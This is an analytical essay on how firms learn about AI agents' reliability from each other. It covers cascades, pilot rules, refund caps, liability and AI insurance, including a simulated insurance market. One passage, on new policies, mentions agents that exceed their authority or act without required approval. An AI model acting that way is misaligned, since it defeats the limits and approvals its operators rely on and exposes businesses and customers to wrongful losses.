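Few shops would volunteer to go first if they could wait for another shop's result. In *Be My Guinea Pig*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) tested this with pairs of players who could try an uncertain option or learn from the other's attempt. When only one player tried it in the first round, at least 96% of the time it was the player the theory had predicted. So people seem quite good at judging when they can leave the risk to someone else. The players also undervalued information, unlike the participants in Kübler and Weizsäcker's experiment, who bought too much of it.

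A government or industry group could pay the first firms to test agents, but it should pay them whether or not they adopt. In this example, a shop expects to lose £40,000 by adopting after a bad pilot. If a £50,000 grant depends on adoption, the shop will adopt whatever the result of its pilot, and other shops will learn nothing from its decision. A vendor's introductory discount can have the same effect.

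A regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision, covers only part of the cost. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that follow the regulator's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines, but they remain liable for harm to others and bear their own losses from a bad agent. A sandbox also doesn't stop companies from watching each other. To get independent decisions, a regulator would have to admit several companies at once, keep their decisions confidential until all had decided, and then publish both the adoptions and the refusals.

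### Showing how far a firm trusts its agent

Firms reveal more about their beliefs when outsiders can see how much they use an agent, as in the earlier example of refund caps. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a more general result by Ali, that people eventually learn the truth if even small differences in belief change their actions. A vendor's marketplace could therefore list each customer's refund cap, the tasks it gives the agent and its next review date, instead of just the number of customers. Some information would still be lost if shops preferred round numbers, as investors often do when they place orders.

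An attractive middle option can undo this advantage. Suppose a shop can also deploy its agent with a £50 cap, gaining £60,000 if the agent is reliable and losing only £5,000 if it isn't.

| The shop's own pilot | Expected gain from full deployment | Expected gain with a £50 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Good (70% confident) | £40,000 | £40,500 |
| Bad (30% confident) | −£40,000 | £14,500 |

The first shop chooses the £50 cap whatever its pilot shows, so the second learns nothing from that choice and does the same, as do all the others. Each expects to gain £27,500. If shops could only deploy fully or reject, the first would expect £20,000 and a late shop, having watched the others choose, would expect £34,500, so the cautious option helps the first shop but harms late ones.

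Scheduled reviews can help, because a shop with a £50 cap keeps collecting evidence. Suppose it reviews the cap after 1,000 refunds and raises it only if the agent has failed at most three times. This review would distinguish good agents from bad ones as reliably as the 1,000-refund public test described earlier. Other shops would learn far more from the raised cap than from the original decision to adopt the agent. Some risks would still be untested, since fraudsters who ignore £50 refunds may appear only once the cap is £500.

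Most of the agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues already had tight limits on how long they could work alone. But the case for publishing such limits rests on theory, and firms may not want competitors to know them.

### Decisions inside the firm

A firm can also keep its managers from overlooking its own evidence. Before looking at what rivals have done, evaluators could record the model version, the number of tasks and failures in the pilot, and the permissions they would grant. They could also set a stopping rule, such as ending the pilot after two wrong refunds or any overpayment above £1,000.

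This makes it harder to explain failures away. If evaluators dismiss half of an agent's failures as odd cases, a bad agent will appear to complete a 100-task pilot without a failure 61% of the time, instead of 37%. A clean result is then only about 1.6 times as likely from a good agent as from a bad one, down from 2.5 times.

The firm doesn't have to follow its pilot's result. After two adoptions in the basic model, a shop that refused the agent because of its own bad pilot would give up £40,000 on average. But managers who adopted the agent despite a bad pilot would know they were relying on other firms' judgement, and could choose a lower cap or an earlier review. Other shops would still see only an adoption, so a private record can prevent mistakes within the firm without ending a rational cascade.

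The order in which evaluators speak also matters. Suppose a senior evaluator is right 75% of the time and two junior ones are each right 70% of the time, based on separate batches of claims. If the senior speaks first, the juniors should defer, and the firm is right 75% of the time. If the juniors speak first, the senior should follow them when they agree and decide when they disagree, and the firm is right about 80% of the time. This advantage disappears if all three have looked at the same claims.

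Managers may still follow their rivals if refusing an agent could damage their careers. A firm could reward a manager for a refusal that the recorded evidence supports, even if the agent later turns out to be reliable. Rewarding every refusal would lead managers to turn down agents that had done well. To check the evidence, the firm could have someone else repeat a few of the pilots.

The evidence for these rules is mostly indirect. The on-screen reminder in Enke's experiment suggests that a small change in procedure can affect how people weigh evidence. The courts where junior judges vote first show that the practice is workable, but not that it improves decisions. The rules are easy to try, and a large company could test them by introducing them in only some departments.

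### What an insurance premium could reveal

An insurer that covers agents at a thousand shops can set its prices using claims from all of them, including shops that would never tell a competitor about a failure. Suppose a shop's agent handles 36,000 refunds a year and each failure costs £50. Failing once in 1,000 refunds would cost the shop £1,800 a year, and failing once in 100 would cost £18,000. A shop quoted £20,000 has good reason to doubt its agent, even though it has seen no other shop's records. In practice, policies usually leave small losses to the policyholder, so shops would learn more from premiums about rare, expensive failures than about ordinary ones.

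Liability rules determine whose losses a firm takes into account. Suppose an unreliable agent would cost a shop £100,000 and its customers another £300,000. If the customers can't recover their money, the shop should adopt the agent when it is more than 50% confident that the agent is reliable. If the shop must compensate them, it needs to be 80% confident. The higher threshold protects customers, but in the earlier example no shop adopted the agent at that threshold.

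Vendors could bear some of this liability instead. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that providers often disclaim responsibility for losses from failures. A vendor that promised to pay for wrong refunds would give shops useful evidence about its agent, because the promise would cost the vendor ten times as much for the bad agent as for the good one.

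According to Xu and colleagues, insurers can't yet set premiums for AI agents from past claims because no claim histories exist, and insurers can price only agents with a defined role and bounded permissions. In their simulated portfolio, charging a single price for each product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. Using records of what the agent did and what the customer stood to lose reduced the error to $569. The researchers wrote the rules that turned the agents' actions into losses, so real claims would be harder to predict.

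*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by an AI insurance company, suggests using test scores to help set premiums because agents change too quickly for past claims to be a good guide. An insurer has reason to choose its tests carefully, since it loses money if they mislead it.

### What insurers offer and exclude

Most of the risk from agents currently falls under cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention it, according to the same report. Insurers call this silent cover. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property policies may pay when an AI failure interrupts a business. A shop with silent cover pays the same premium whether or not it uses an agent, so it can't learn anything about the agent's reliability from the price.

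Silent cover also gives the shop less reason to test. In the earlier example, a 100-task pilot was worth £26,900 to the first shop. If the shop's existing policy paid 80% of the loss from a bad agent, the pilot would be worth only about £1,600.

Some insurers are excluding these risks. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude injury, property damage or related harms caused by generative AI from general liability policies. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the clauses define generative AI to include any trained model that can create "content or responses", which would probably include most AI agents. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional errors.

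In July 2026 it was still unclear how many insurers would use the standard clauses, though a lawyer told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption. If fifty insurers use them, they may have copied the same wording because none of them could price the risk, so a shop shouldn't treat this as fifty separate judgments that agents are unsafe. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

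Other insurers, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell cover specifically for AI, for risks such as false outputs and models that perform worse than expected (Rooprai and Saini, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026). From January 2027, Cowbell will offer US businesses a policy for agents that exceed their authority, act without a required approval or produce inaccurate outputs. It may cover money that an agent pays out wrongly, the cost of correcting its errors and claims by people it harms (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026).

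In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to insurers, says that most companies have not bought AI-specific insurance. Firms therefore can't yet learn much from premiums about which agents are reliable.

### A simulated insurance market

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) simulated what might happen if such insurance were widely available. A language model made the decisions for 300 firms. Over 300 simulated days, the firms could buy AI from four vendors and see what some of their peers did. The researchers ran the market three times with insurance and three times without, using matching starting conditions. They estimated losses from an AI agent's performance on office tasks, and the simulated insurers based premiums partly on recent losses across each industry.

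| Average result after 300 days | With insurance | Without insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 84.4% | 75.0% |
| Bankrupt firms | 1.3 | 4.3 |

Insurance mainly sped up adoption. The gap in adoption between paired runs averaged 26 to 30 percentage points over the full runs, but had shrunk to between 6 and 13 points by the end.

Some of this effect was built into the design. Yuan and colleagues programmed paid claims to reduce a firm's panic, which could spread to other firms, and to weaken its memory of losses. Insurance therefore reduced firms' responses to bad news as well as paying for damage. If real firms reacted the same way, an insured firm might keep a bad agent for longer, and its competitors would be less likely to hear about the agent's problems.

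The simulation also held constant two common problems in insurance: customers may take less care once they have cover, and those with the riskiest agents may be the most eager to buy it. The two vendors with the lowest built-in risk had the largest market shares when insurance was available, but the study doesn't report their shares without it. So the results support the claim that insurance increases adoption, but not the claim that premiums steer firms towards more reliable agents.

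### Costs and risks compared

| Measure | Main cost | Evidence | Risk of blocking useful adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen early decisions | Early firms lose the benefit of watching others | Theory and simulations | Moderate, because later firms may wait for the first group |
| Visible limits and dated reviews | Staff time, and disclosure to competitors | Theory | Low if reviews take place, but firms may otherwise stay at a cautious middle option |
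| Rules inside the firm | Some staff time | Theory and related experiments | Low, unless managers gain from every refusal |
| Insurance and liability | Premiums, legal costs and claims handling | One simulation of insurance, and few policies so far | High if firms face heavy liability without cover, but cheap cover may encourage too much adoption |

A shop can begin with written records and dated reviews, which don't need anyone else's cooperation. Guinea pigs need an organiser that benefits from later firms' decisions, and an insurer might suit. In the example with 100 shops, compensating the eleven guinea pigs would cost about £110,000, and the other 89 shops would gain about £920,000 in total. But an insurer would save money only when its customers avoided bad agents, not when they adopted good ones they would otherwise have turned down, so it might favour tests that are too strict.
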